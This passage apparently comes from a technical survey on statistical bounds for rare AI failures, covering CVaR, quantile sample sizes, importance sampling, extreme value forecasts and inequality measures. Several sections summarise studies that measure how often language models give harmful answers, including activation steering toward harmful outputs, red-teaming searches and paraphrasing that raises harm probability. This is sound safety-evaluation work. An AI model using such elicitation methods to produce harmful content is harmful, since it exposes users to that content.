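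Adding the disasters to the chatbot's loss distribution barely changes the quantile. The new 0.95-quantile is the old 0.95005-quantile, and it would be the same if each disaster had a loss of 2 instead of 1,000,000. A sample can bound how much probability lies above a point, and VaR depends only on that. CVaR also depends on how far above the point the losses lie, and a sample contains no information about this for unseen losses.

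Quantile bounds can do without a known maximum loss only up to a quantile level that depends on the sample size. With the 20 toxicity scores, even at level 0.9 the only bound left is the maximum possible loss.

### How much of a CVaR bound is the assumed maximum

The largest of 1,000 losses lies below the b-quantile with probability at most b¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 when b = 0.997. So with 95 percent confidence, at most 0.3 percent of outputs are worse than the worst one in the sample. The data don't limit how much worse they can be, so the bound has to assign that 0.3 percent the known maximum loss B.

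At level 0.99, the CVaR averages over the worst 1 percent of outputs, and 0.3 percent is about 30 percent of that. Using the largest observation alone, the bound is

CVaR ≤ 0.70 × X₍ₙ₎ + 0.30 × B

If all 1,000 losses are 0, the bound is still 0.30 × B, and no valid method can give a lower one. Suppose a method did. Consider a system whose loss is B with probability slightly below 0.3 percent and 0 otherwise, so that its CVaR is just under 0.30 × B but above the method's bound. This system produces 1,000 zeros more than 5 percent of the time, and the method's bound would be too low each time.

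The table gives the smallest valid upper bound after 1,000 losses of 0, with δ = 0.05.

| Measure | Maximum loss 1 | Maximum loss 100 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at level 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| CVaR at level 0.95 | 0.06 | 6 |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | 0.30 | 30 |
| CVaR at level 0.999 | 1 | 100 |

At level 0.999 the worst 0.1 percent could lie entirely outside the sample, so the bound is the maximum whatever the data show.

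Confidence bands rely on the maximum even more, because they must cover the other ranks too. The highest step of a Berk-Jones band for 1,000 losses at δ = 0.1 is at about 0.994, so the maximum gets about 60 percent of the weight in the CVaR bound at level 0.99. In the 500-threshold image experiment of Snell and colleagues, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band bounded the CVaR at level 0.9 by 0.97, when the actual value was 0.23. The assumed maximum loss of 1 contributes about 0.96 of that bound. With the truncated Berk-Jones band, the bound was 0.42 and the actual value 0.21, and the maximum contributes at least 0.18 of the bound.

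A guarantee that holds on average still depends on the maximum loss B, but less than a high-probability guarantee does. After 1,000 losses of 0, the rule of Yeh and colleagues with t = 0 gives a CVaR bound of 0.10 × B at level 0.99, a third of the high-probability bound.

### Ways round the theorem, and their costs

Catherine Chen's *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (2023) lists the theorem's assumptions. Every distribution in the class must have a finite mean, every real number must be the mean of some distribution in the class, and any mixture of two distributions in the class must also belong to it. A developer can get a finite bound only by excluding enough distributions to break one of these conditions.

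Some losses have a natural maximum. For example, a program cannot miss more than 100 percent of a tumour's pixels. For such losses, the assumption of a known maximum holds automatically, and in large samples a bound that relies on it can lose almost no precision. Gaffke's interval shows this for the mean, as does an earlier valid interval by Romano and Wolf. Other losses have no such limit. Bates and colleagues give the example of the distance between the true point and the nearest point in a prediction set. Chen and colleagues justify assuming a bounded loss by saying that designers often give ratings a fixed range, but they also suggest using a negated reward from a Bradley-Terry model as the loss. Such a model estimates scores from people's choices between pairs of answers, and those scores have no fixed range.

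A developer can clip the losses, replacing every loss above some b with b, and bound the CVaR of the clipped loss. This requires no assumption about the maximum loss, but a loss of 1,000,000 then counts only as b. The developer can at least bound how often clipping occurs. If none of 1,000 losses exceeds b, then with 95 percent confidence at most 0.3 percent of future losses will.

**A bound on a moment.** To get from the clipped loss back to the real one, the developer needs a limit on what clipping removed. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019), on choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, assumes that the mean of |X|ᵖ is at most m for some p above 1. Cutting off the losses above a high enough b then changes the CVaR by at most

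m / ((1−β) bᵖ⁻¹)

Suppose the mean of the squared loss is at most 1, β = 0.95, and all 1,000 calibration losses are 0. Clipping losses at b = 20 gives a bound of 1.2 on the clipped CVaR, plus a correction of 1.0 for losses above 20, for a total of 2.2. With b = 5 the correction alone is 4, and with b = 100 the bound on the clipped CVaR alone is 6, so both totals are larger. Using a sharper inequality to bound the correction roughly halves the best total, but if the maximum loss were known to be 1, the CVaR bound would be 0.06.

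More data reduce the error more slowly when only lower-order moments of the loss are bounded. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) reviews results for unbounded losses in which the (1+λ)-th moment is bounded and the error shrinks like n^(−λ/(1+λ)). Halving the error takes four times as much data when λ = 1 and eight times as much when λ = 0.5.

The data cannot confirm the moment assumption. The disasters in the first example raise the mean squared loss by 50 million, but 95 percent of samples contain none.

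For the mean of unbounded losses, Bates and colleagues use an inequality by Pinelis and Utev that requires a limit on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Such a limit implies that losses are not too rare. If a share p of outputs have the same positive loss and the rest have none, the coefficient is √(1/p − 1), which is 141 when one output in 20,000 has a loss. A developer who assumes that the coefficient is at most 10 has assumed that at least about 1 percent of outputs have a positive loss. If 1,000 sampled outputs all have zero loss, the inequality then gives an upper bound of 0 on the mean.

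When nobody knows the coefficient, Bates and colleagues suggest treating it as a sensitivity parameter or estimating it from the sample. In their simulations with gamma, squared-t and log-normal losses, the bound with an estimated coefficient kept its coverage. The normal margin was much tighter throughout, but its coverage fell far short for heavy-tailed losses. If disasters are possible but the sample contains none, the estimated coefficient will be too low.

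Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, prove one-sided results for unbounded losses that are sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, meaning roughly that the probability of a loss above x falls at least as fast as it would for a normal or an exponential distribution. Suppose this probability is at most e⁻ˣ. If an event happens once in 20,000 answers and always causes the same loss, that loss can then be at most 9.9, and the event raises the CVaR at level 0.95 by at most about 0.01 instead of 1,000. This limit comes almost entirely from the assumption, and there are no data that far into the tail to check it.

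The developer can bound the VaR, a quantile of the loss, instead of the CVaR. This requires neither a known maximum loss nor an assumption about the tail, but it does not limit how severe losses above the quantile can be.

### Does a cap decide the answer in advance?

A critic can object that capping a score at 1 limits, by definition, how bad the worst harm can be. If an insult and instructions for a poisoning both score 1, as in the earlier example, the bound may be valid for the score and still be badly misleading about harm.

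A higher cap keeps severe harm from looking mild, but it requires a much larger sample. If a poisoning is 1,000 times as bad as the worst insult, the developer could score the insult 1 and set the maximum at 1,000. The smallest valid bound on the CVaR at level 0.99 after 1,000 harmless answers then rises from 0.30 to about 300, which is too high to be useful. To bring it back to 0.30, the developer would need about a million harmless answers.

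Every finite bound on a CVaR assumes some limit on unseen losses, and a maximum is an explicit limit and the easiest to understand and dispute. Few readers could judge whether a mean squared loss of 1 or a coefficient of variation of 10 is plausible for a chatbot. A reader who thinks the maximum is too low can also recompute the bound without new data. With 1,000 losses and a worst observed loss of 0.9, the bound on the CVaR at level 0.99 is 0.93 if the maximum is 1 and 3.6 if it is 10.

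This reply is statistically correct, but it works only if the raters' scale was fine enough. If some calibration answers already scored 1, the scores don't show which were insults and which were far worse, so raising the maximum also means rating those answers again. The objection therefore applies more to the choice of score than to the bound. A developer can partly address it by reporting the share of answers that reach the cap alongside the CVaR. If none of the 1,000 calibration answers reaches it, the true share is at most 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, however much worse than 1 such answers might be.

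## How many calibration samples extreme quantiles and CVaR require

The limit of 0.3 percent came from a fixed sample of 1,000 outputs. A developer can also choose the limit first and solve for the number of outputs needed. An exact formula gives this number for a quantile, while for CVaR it depends on how accurate the bound has to be. For failures as rare as one in a million, both measures require millions of scored outputs, and methods that need fewer rely on stronger assumptions.

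### The smallest sample that bounds a quantile

The chance that n independent losses all fall below the β-quantile is at most βⁿ. The largest of them is therefore a valid upper bound on the quantile, at confidence 1−δ, whenever

βⁿ ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln β

When β is close to 1, a distribution-free upper bound on the β-quantile with confidence 1−δ requires at least about ln(1/δ)/(1−β) calibration samples, or 3/(1−β) when δ = 0.05. Samuel Wilks worked out similar sample sizes in 1941 for tolerance limits, which let a manufacturer state a range that contains at least a given share of its products.

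No method can guarantee an informative bound with fewer losses, for much the same reason that none can bound CVaR without a known maximum. If slightly more than a share 1−β of a chatbot's answers start to have a huge loss M, the β-quantile rises to M. A sample of n answers includes none of these with probability just under βⁿ, and it then looks like a sample from the original chatbot. A valid method can therefore report a bound below M on at most a share δ/βⁿ of the original chatbot's samples. M can be any possible loss, so on the other samples the bound must be infinite, or equal to the maximum loss if there is one. With 200 losses, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, that happens at least about 63 percent of the time.

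The table gives the smallest n for which a finite bound is always possible. The second column is for the on-average guarantee, and the last is for a DKW band at δ = 0.05.

| Level β | On average | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | DKW band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 14,979 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1.5 million |
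| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 150 million |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent requires about 50 percent more losses, whereas each extra nine in β requires ten times as many, or a hundred times as many with a DKW band. Snell and colleagues derive the rule for bounding a quantile with a DKW band. The rule works only if β plus the band's width is at most 1, which requires n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2(1−β)²).

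### What a larger sample buys

At the minimum n, the bound is the largest loss in the sample, so one mistaken rating can determine it. With 299 losses, the largest lies on average at the 0.9967-quantile, well above the 0.99-quantile it is meant to bound.

Good systems also often fail the test. Suppose the developer needs the 0.99-quantile to be at most α, and only 0.5 percent of outputs exceed α, half the permitted share. To pass, all 299 losses must be at or below α, which happens with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22 percent.

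A larger sample lets the developer use a lower order statistic. The bound may leave j losses above it if

P( Binomial(n, 1−β) ≤ j ) ≤ δ

For β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, leaving one loss above the bound requires at least 473 losses, and leaving two requires at least 628. With 1,000 losses, the probability of at most four exceedances is 2.9 percent and that of at most five is 6.6 percent, which is above the 5 percent limit. So j is 4, and the bound is the fifth-largest loss.

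| Losses n | Losses above the bound | Average position of the bound | Chance that the system above passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.9967-quantile | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.9950-quantile | 44% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.9916-quantile | nearly 100% |

A developer who collects the bare minimum should therefore expect to reject many acceptable systems.

### What selection costs

A developer who compares m candidate settings with Bonferroni's correction replaces δ with δ/m, which raises the minimum n by ln m / (−ln β) for any δ. At β = 0.99, comparing 100 candidates raises the minimum from 299 losses to 757. The minimum is 528 for 10 candidates, 917 for 500, and 1,215 for 10,000.

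These figures are for the largest loss of each setting. With 1,000 losses, a developer with one setting can use the fifth-largest loss, but a developer with 100 settings has to use the second-largest loss of each.

Selecting a setting doesn't always require more losses. With monotone losses, or a testing order fixed beforehand, 299 are still enough. A developer can also choose a setting with one sample and bound its quantile with 299 fresh losses. For 100 settings, this takes fewer losses in total than Bonferroni's correction if the developer can choose well with fewer than 458, but it leaves no second candidate if the chosen setting fails.

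### The effective tail sample for CVaR

Most of the information about the CVaR comes from the worst share 1−β of the losses, so the relevant count is the effective tail sample size, n(1−β). A thousand losses contain about 50 tail cases at level 0.95, 10 at 0.99 and one at 0.999.

For losses between 0 and B, the error of a CVaR estimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the expected number of calibration samples above the β-quantile. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with the threshold t set to the β-quantile.

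1. The excess over t is zero in all but a share 1−β of cases and never larger than B, so its variance is at most (1−β)B².
2. The average of n excesses therefore has a standard error of at most B√((1−β)/n).
3. The formula divides this average by 1−β, so the standard error for the CVaR is at most B/√(n(1−β)).

For a large sample from a continuous distribution, the standard error is

√( (s² + β d²) / (n(1−β)) )

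where s is the standard deviation of the losses in the tail and d is the difference between the CVaR and the VaR. The term with s comes from variation in how bad the tail cases are. The term with d comes from variation in how many of them the sample happens to contain, and it remains even if all severe failures are equally bad. For losses between 0 and 1, the whole expression is at most √(β/(n(1−β))).

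The table gives the approximate number of losses a developer needs to get a 95 percent upper bound on CVaR that is no more than 0.1 above the sample CVaR. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and vary as much as possible.

| Level β | Normal margin | Brown's inequality | DKW inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,400 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.95 | 5,100 | 41,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.99 | 27,000 | 205,000 | 1.5 million |
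| 0.999 | 270,000 | 2 million | 150 million |

The normal margin, which is reliable only in large samples, requires between 240 and 270 tail cases at every level. Halving the error to 0.05 or doubling the range of the losses quadruples the number of losses required. Choosing among 100 settings with Bonferroni's correction also quadruples it, because the normal quantile rises from 1.645 to 3.29.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Consider two systems whose outputs score 1 when they fail and 0 otherwise. The first fails on 1 percent of outputs, so its CVaR at level 0.99 is 1. The second fails on 0.9 percent, so its CVaR is 0.9. A method accurate to within 0.1 should report a bound below 1 for the second system at least half the time, but a valid method may report one for the first system at most 5 percent of the time.

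Any method that meets both conditions is also a statistical test of which system produced the sample. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best such test counts the failures and compares the count with a cut-off. In n outputs, the expected counts differ by 0.001n, and the first system's count has a standard deviation of √(0.0099n). The difference must be 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 27,000 outputs, the same as for the normal margin. Brown's inequality requires nearly eight times as many. Gaffke's bound, which reduces to the Clopper-Pearson bound here, requires close to the minimum number.

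Certifying a system takes fewer samples if it never fails. If every loss is 0, 2,995 samples are enough to bound the CVaR at level 0.99 by 0.1. The required sample size n then grows in proportion to 1/ε rather than 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy.

To show with 95 percent confidence that at most one output in a million fails severely, a developer needs about three million independent outputs without a failure. At one minute per output, rating them by hand would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time rater. If one output fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million outputs in total.

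### Importance sampling

A developer can use fewer samples by drawing them from a distribution in which failures are common and then correcting for the change. To estimate the probability that a model p gives a harmful answer, the developer samples answers x from another model q, assigns each harmful answer the value p(x)/q(x) and each harmless answer 0, and averages these values over all the samples. If q gives a harmful answer 5,000 times as often as p does, the harmful answers have an average value of about 1/5,000. The estimate is correct in expectation if q can produce every harmful answer that p can.

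Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt at a time. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they blend in the original model's token probabilities and switch back to the original model after the first several tokens. They tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests and compared the results with 10,000 direct samples per request. Importance sampling reached similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, a set of 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answers about 95 percent of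 the time.

The comparison leaves out requests for which none of 10,000 direct samples was harmful, so it does not test the method on the rarest failures. Some of the published estimates are far below the range tested, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Tests that check one output per prompt miss much of this risk. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 random samples. A precise estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to a population of prompts, because rewording a request can greatly change the risk. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent when another model paraphrased the request without trying to break the safeguards.

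In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a small language model's most likely next token is a particular rare one when the inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They allowed each method 2¹⁶ model calls (about 66,000) and used 2³² direct samples (about 4.3 billion) to establish the true values. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights them, did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's activations.

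If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest tokens. A zero estimate is the most dangerous kind of error because it makes a real failure look impossible. One of the activation methods that Wu and Hilton compared avoids zeros by splitting each recorded activation into two parts and recombining parts from different activations, which turns n activations into n² artificial ones. It tends to overestimate because the two parts are not really independent.

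The best method depends on how heavily underestimates are weighted relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that works through a series of increasingly strict thresholds. When the two errors counted about equally, it was more accurate than the recombination method in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a model with two layers. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

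Importance sampling does not reduce the sample sizes that distribution-free guarantees require. The weights average 1 over the outputs of the unsafe model, so some outputs have a weight of at least 1, and the unsafe model produces these no more often than the original does. If undiscovered harmful outputs are among them, n samples from the unsafe model are no more likely to include them than n ordinary samples. An upper limit on the probability of harm that holds whatever the harmful outputs look like therefore cannot fall below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. The improvement comes from assuming that the unsafe model fails in the same ways as the original, only more often. This is plausible when the harm is compliance with a known type of request, and much less plausible for failures nobody has thought of.

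### Splitting a rare event into common ones

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers by multiplying larger probabilities. For example, one in 10,000 is the product of four probabilities of one in ten. The procedure draws 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the worst answers. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change whose answer is less severe than the cut-off for those 100, until it has 1,000 prompts again. It repeats this until the answers reach the target severity, and each completed round multiplies the estimate by one tenth.

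The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it used 3,700 evaluations to estimate a 0.03 percent probability that an answer has at least 20,000 tokens. Direct sampling with as many evaluations would produce about one such answer on average, and none 29 percent of the time. In four test cases, the method's average over five runs agreed with direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover, and warn that ties between equally severe answers can bias the estimate.

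These probabilities are for artificial prompts, which are random sequences of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. Replacing that small model with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of about 100. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of an extremely long answer was 54.5 percent under one prompt distribution and 0.9 percent under another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a common basis for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

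### Seeking out failures

Red teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave, finds severe failures much faster than random sampling. It does not measure how common they are, because the searcher selects prompts that cause failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and may miss others by trying the wrong prompts.

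A distribution-free guarantee is still possible for attack prompts. If an attack program with fixed settings generates 299 independent prompts, the largest loss bounds the 0.99-quantile for prompts from that program, but not for prompts from ordinary users or another attacker. If the program learns from each result before writing the next prompt, the prompts are no longer independent and the bound does not apply.

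A developer who knows what share of normal use is risky can test only the risky cases and still bound how often they cause failures in normal use. Suppose that 1 percent of a chatbot's prompts concern chemistry, and that 2,995 random chemistry prompts produce no severe failure. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.1 percent of chemistry prompts cause severe failures, so at most one in 100,000 of all prompts is a chemistry prompt that does. Establishing the same bound by sampling from all prompts would take about 300,000 prompts. The result does not limit failures among the other 99 percent of prompts, where the developer must either test about 300,000 prompts to get a similar bound or assume that failures do not occur.

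### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Extreme value theory studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the sample grows, and statisticians use this to predict events more extreme than any on record. Jones and colleagues apply the theory to language models.

A prompt that gets a safe answer once might still produce a harmful answer one time in 1,000. This chance is called the prompt's elicitation probability, and the method forecasts the highest one among many future prompts.

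1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation prompt, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The line means that −ln p falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.001, then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the forecast probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 is 0.02.

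Jones and colleagues tested this extrapolation on prompts meant to elicit information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. Overall, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. The extrapolation was too low in 34 percent of cases, and the log-normal method in 72 percent. In most of these tests, the target was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller experiment that counted useful answers by repeated sampling.

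Later work has addressed the amount of computation needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues use their importance sampling estimates in a similar forecast. They generated 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. This test is easier than forecasting for real deployment because the predicted group was only about twice as large as the group used for the forecast, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request into both.

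Another approach extrapolates across models instead of prompts. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* blends a model with an altered version that fails often, measures the failure rate of blends that also fail often, and extrapolates to the original model. The trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale when failure rates are below 50 percent, but the post describes this as an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

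### For and against extrapolation

One argument for extrapolation is that the sample sizes above can be impractical. A company whose model answers a billion prompts a day cannot test a billion prompts before deciding whether to release it. After 1,000 clean outputs, the distribution-free limit of 0.3 percent still allows three million failures a day, which is too loose to help with that decision. Elicitation probabilities also contain information that a count of failures discards. Two models may both pass all 1,000 tests, but if the worst prompt has a 20 percent chance of producing harm in one model and a 0.001 percent chance in the other, the first is more dangerous. Forecasts can also be tested, at least up to the largest sample that anyone can collect.

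The distribution-free objection is that a sample cannot show what the tail looks like beyond its largest values. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model misbehave. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase 90 percent of the time, and when it does, the fitted line depends only on ordinary prompts. The forecast is then the same whether or not the phrase exists, although the phrase would cause about ten failures in 100,000 prompts. The distribution-free limit from the same sample, which contains no failures, is loose but correct because it allows for 300 failures in 100,000 prompts.

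Extreme value theory does not settle the disagreement, because its theorems describe what happens as the sample grows without limit. They do not establish whether the ten worst of 1,000 prompts are far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates, depend heavily on a few prompts, and assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time in their experiments, but a developer cannot rely on that figure as a failure probability δ for a new model.

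Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones works well when the rare failures are extreme versions of the common ones, as when a model's refusals weaken gradually as requests become more cleverly worded. When a rare failure has a separate cause, such as a hidden trigger, a software fault or a new kind of attack, the only protection is to sample enough prompts to encounter it or to search for it directly.

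## Bounds on inequality, dispersion and differences between groups

The bounds so far limit how large a system's losses are, but not how unevenly they are distributed. In *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023) extend their Quantile Risk Control method to measures of inequality and to gaps between groups.

### Measures of inequality

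The Gini coefficient is the standard measure of income inequality. For non-negative losses with a positive mean it is

G = E|X − X′| / (2·E[X]) = ∫₀¹ (2p−1) F⁻¹(p) dp / ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dp

where X′ is a second, independent draw of the loss. It is 0 when all losses are equal and approaches 1 when a tiny share of cases bears the whole loss. For n losses sorted from x₁ to xₙ, the formula becomes

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

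Suppose four users have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so G = (−0.3 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.8) / (4 × 1.0) = 0.40. For the 20 toxicity scores, G is 0.65, because two answers account for 1.50 of the total of 2.60. Each score is for one answer, so 0.65 measures inequality between answers, and it would measure inequality between people only if each loss belonged to a different person.

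The Atkinson index has a parameter ε ≥ 0 that sets which end of the distribution counts most:

A = 1 − (E[X^(1−ε)])^(1/(1−ε)) / E[X]

At ε = 1 the numerator becomes the geometric mean. For the four users, A is 0.14 at ε = 0.5 and 0.26 at ε = 1. A larger ε gives more weight to the lowest values, which belong to the poorest people when the index measures incomes but to the people the system serves best when it measures losses. If the first user's loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001, nobody is worse off, yet the index at ε = 1 rises from 0.26 to 0.74. Anyone who applies the index to losses should therefore keep ε small.

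The difference between two groups is usually measured by the gap |T(F₁) − T(F₂)|, where F₁ and F₂ are the groups' loss distributions and T is a risk measure such as the median or the CVaR. With more than two groups, one can take the largest gap between any pair.

### Bounds from one side are not enough

The bands of Snell and colleagues lie below the CDF, so they give upper bounds on every quantile but no lower bounds. Suppose 99 percent of a chatbot's answers score 0 and 1 percent score 0.01. The CDF of these scores lies above the band from the 20 toxicity scores at every point, and their Gini coefficient is 0.99. The band therefore cannot rule out extreme inequality, however equal the sampled scores are.

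Bounding a ratio from above requires an upper bound on the numerator and a lower bound on the denominator, and bounding the gap between two groups likewise requires an upper bound for one group and a lower bound for the other. If the developer knows only that the median loss is at most 0.3 in each group, the gap between the medians could be as large as 0.3.

Deng and colleagues get the missing curve by reversing the sign of every loss. The largest loss becomes the smallest, and the heights b₁ to bₙ of a one-sided band apply to the reversed sample too. In terms of the original losses, with probability at least 1−δ,

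F(x) ≤ 1 − bₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ for every x below X₍ᵢ₎, for all i at once

With the Kolmogorov-Smirnov heights from the 20 scores, b₂₀ is 0.768, so up to 23.2 percent of answers may score below 0.01, the lowest score in the sample. A lower bound on the mean has to count these as 0. (The version of the upper curve in the body of the paper is off by one rank. The one in its appendix is right.)

Deng and colleagues write that this construction makes it unnecessary to compute each curve at level δ/2. That is a mistake. With a sample of one loss X, the height b₁ is δ, so the lower curve is valid when F(X) ≥ δ and the upper curve when F(X) ≤ 1−δ. Since F(X) is uniform for a continuous loss, both are valid with probability only 1−2δ. Their proof covers each curve separately, so a developer who wants both to be valid with probability 1−δ should compute the heights at δ/2. Halving δ widens the band only slightly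 when δ is already small, by about 4 percent for a DKW band at δ = 0.00025.

### From a two-sided band to a Gini bound

Write Q⁺(p) for the band's upper bound on the p-quantile and Q⁻(p) for its lower bound. Deng and colleagues bound the Gini coefficient by

2∫p Q⁺(p) dp / ∫Q⁻(p) dp − 1

In their appendix they also bound a wider family of Gini coefficients, and for the ordinary one that formula is

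1 − 2∫(1−p) Q⁻(p) dp / ∫Q⁺(p) dp

Without a band, the two expressions are equal. With one, they can differ enormously, because each assumes high losses in one place and low losses in another, which no single distribution may be able to combine. The tightest possible bound comes from the worst distribution that fits inside the band. G is at most g exactly when

∫ (2p − 1 − g) F⁻¹(p) dp ≤ 0

The weight in brackets is negative below p = (1+g)/2 and positive above it. The worst-case distribution therefore follows Q⁻ up to that level and Q⁺ beyond it, and bisection gives the smallest valid g.

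The table applies all three to the 20 toxicity scores and to 2,000 scores in the same proportions, using a two-sided DKW band at δ = 0.1.

| Bound on the Gini coefficient | 20 scores | 2,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula | above 1 | 1.48 |
| Appendix formula | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Worst distribution in the band | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value in the sample | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Since no Gini coefficient exceeds 1, the main formula gives no information here even with 2,000 losses.

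The same band bounds the Atkinson index for every ε at once, but for ε ≥ 1 the bound is always 1 unless losses have a known positive minimum. The band's upper curve allows some probability below the lowest observed loss, and if the losses there are 0, the geometric mean is 0 and the index is 1.

Before this work, economists had distribution-free intervals for the Gini coefficient with weaker guarantees. In *Estimation of Gini Index within Pre-Specified Error Bound*, Chattopadhyay and De (2015) give a procedure that samples until the interval is as narrow as the user requested, and prove that the interval's coverage is correct in the limit as the requested width shrinks.

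### Fitting the band to the measure

A Berk-Jones band gives every rank the same chance of failing, whatever the developer wants to bound. Deng and colleagues instead search for the heights that give the lowest bound on a chosen measure. For a distortion risk measure, they minimise

Σ X₍ᵢ₎ · (area under ψ between bᵢ₋₁ and bᵢ)

where b₀ = 0, and the sum has a final term in which the maximum loss takes the remaining probability. The constraint is that n sorted uniform numbers all clear their heights with probability at least 1−δ, which Moscovich's software computes exactly, along with its derivatives.

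The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the losses in two.
2. On one half, train a small neural network to output the heights, starting from the Berk-Jones heights and then lowering the bound by gradient descent.
3. Lower all the heights by the same small amount until the exact probability is at least 1−δ, since gradient descent may have violated the constraint slightly.
4. Put the heights on the order statistics of the other half and compute the bound.

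The split matters because the developer must fix the heights of any band before seeing the losses they apply to. Otherwise the true failure rate may be well above δ. Deng and colleagues do not mention a split when describing their experiments, and they recommend overfitting the network, arguing that a bound does not need to generalise. If they used the same losses to choose the heights and to compute the bounds, the stated guarantee does not hold for their optimised bounds.

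### Gaps between groups

To bound a gap, the developer collects losses from each group, computes a two-sided band for each, and derives limits L_g ≤ T(F_g) ≤ U_g from it. The gap between two groups is then at most the larger of U₁ − L₂ and U₂ − L₁. With K groups, if each band has failure probability δ/K, the bounds hold for all pairs simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

For example, suppose two groups have 100 losses each and δ = 0.05. Bounding both medians above and below takes four bounds, each at level 0.0125. The binomial calculation for a single quantile then bounds each group's median between its 39th and 62nd smallest losses. Even if the two samples were identical, the bound on the gap between the medians would be the difference between those two losses.

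The developer doesn't need to split δ among the groups if the goal is only to certify that every group is below a limit α fixed beforehand. A false certificate requires some group to exceed α while its own bound is below α, and the probability that this group's bound fails in this way is at most δ. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) uses this reasoning for a safety check in gallbladder surgery. It tests each group separately and takes the largest p-value, which is equivalent to choosing the most cautious of the groups' thresholds. Because one threshold then applies to everyone, the developer needs group labels only for the calibration data. This matters in the paper because one group consists of videos on which experts disagreed, and nobody can know that about a new video.

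Snell and colleagues tested group bounds on the Nursery dataset, which ranks school applicants in five categories. They trained a logistic regression on 8,683 applications and compared families whose finances are labelled "convenient" or "inconvenient". The loss penalised both leaving out the correct category and including wrong ones, with a heavier penalty for leaving out a higher-priority correct category. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 500 losses per group and bounded the CVaR at level 0.9 with δ = 0.05. The truncated Berk-Jones band gave the lowest bound for both groups.

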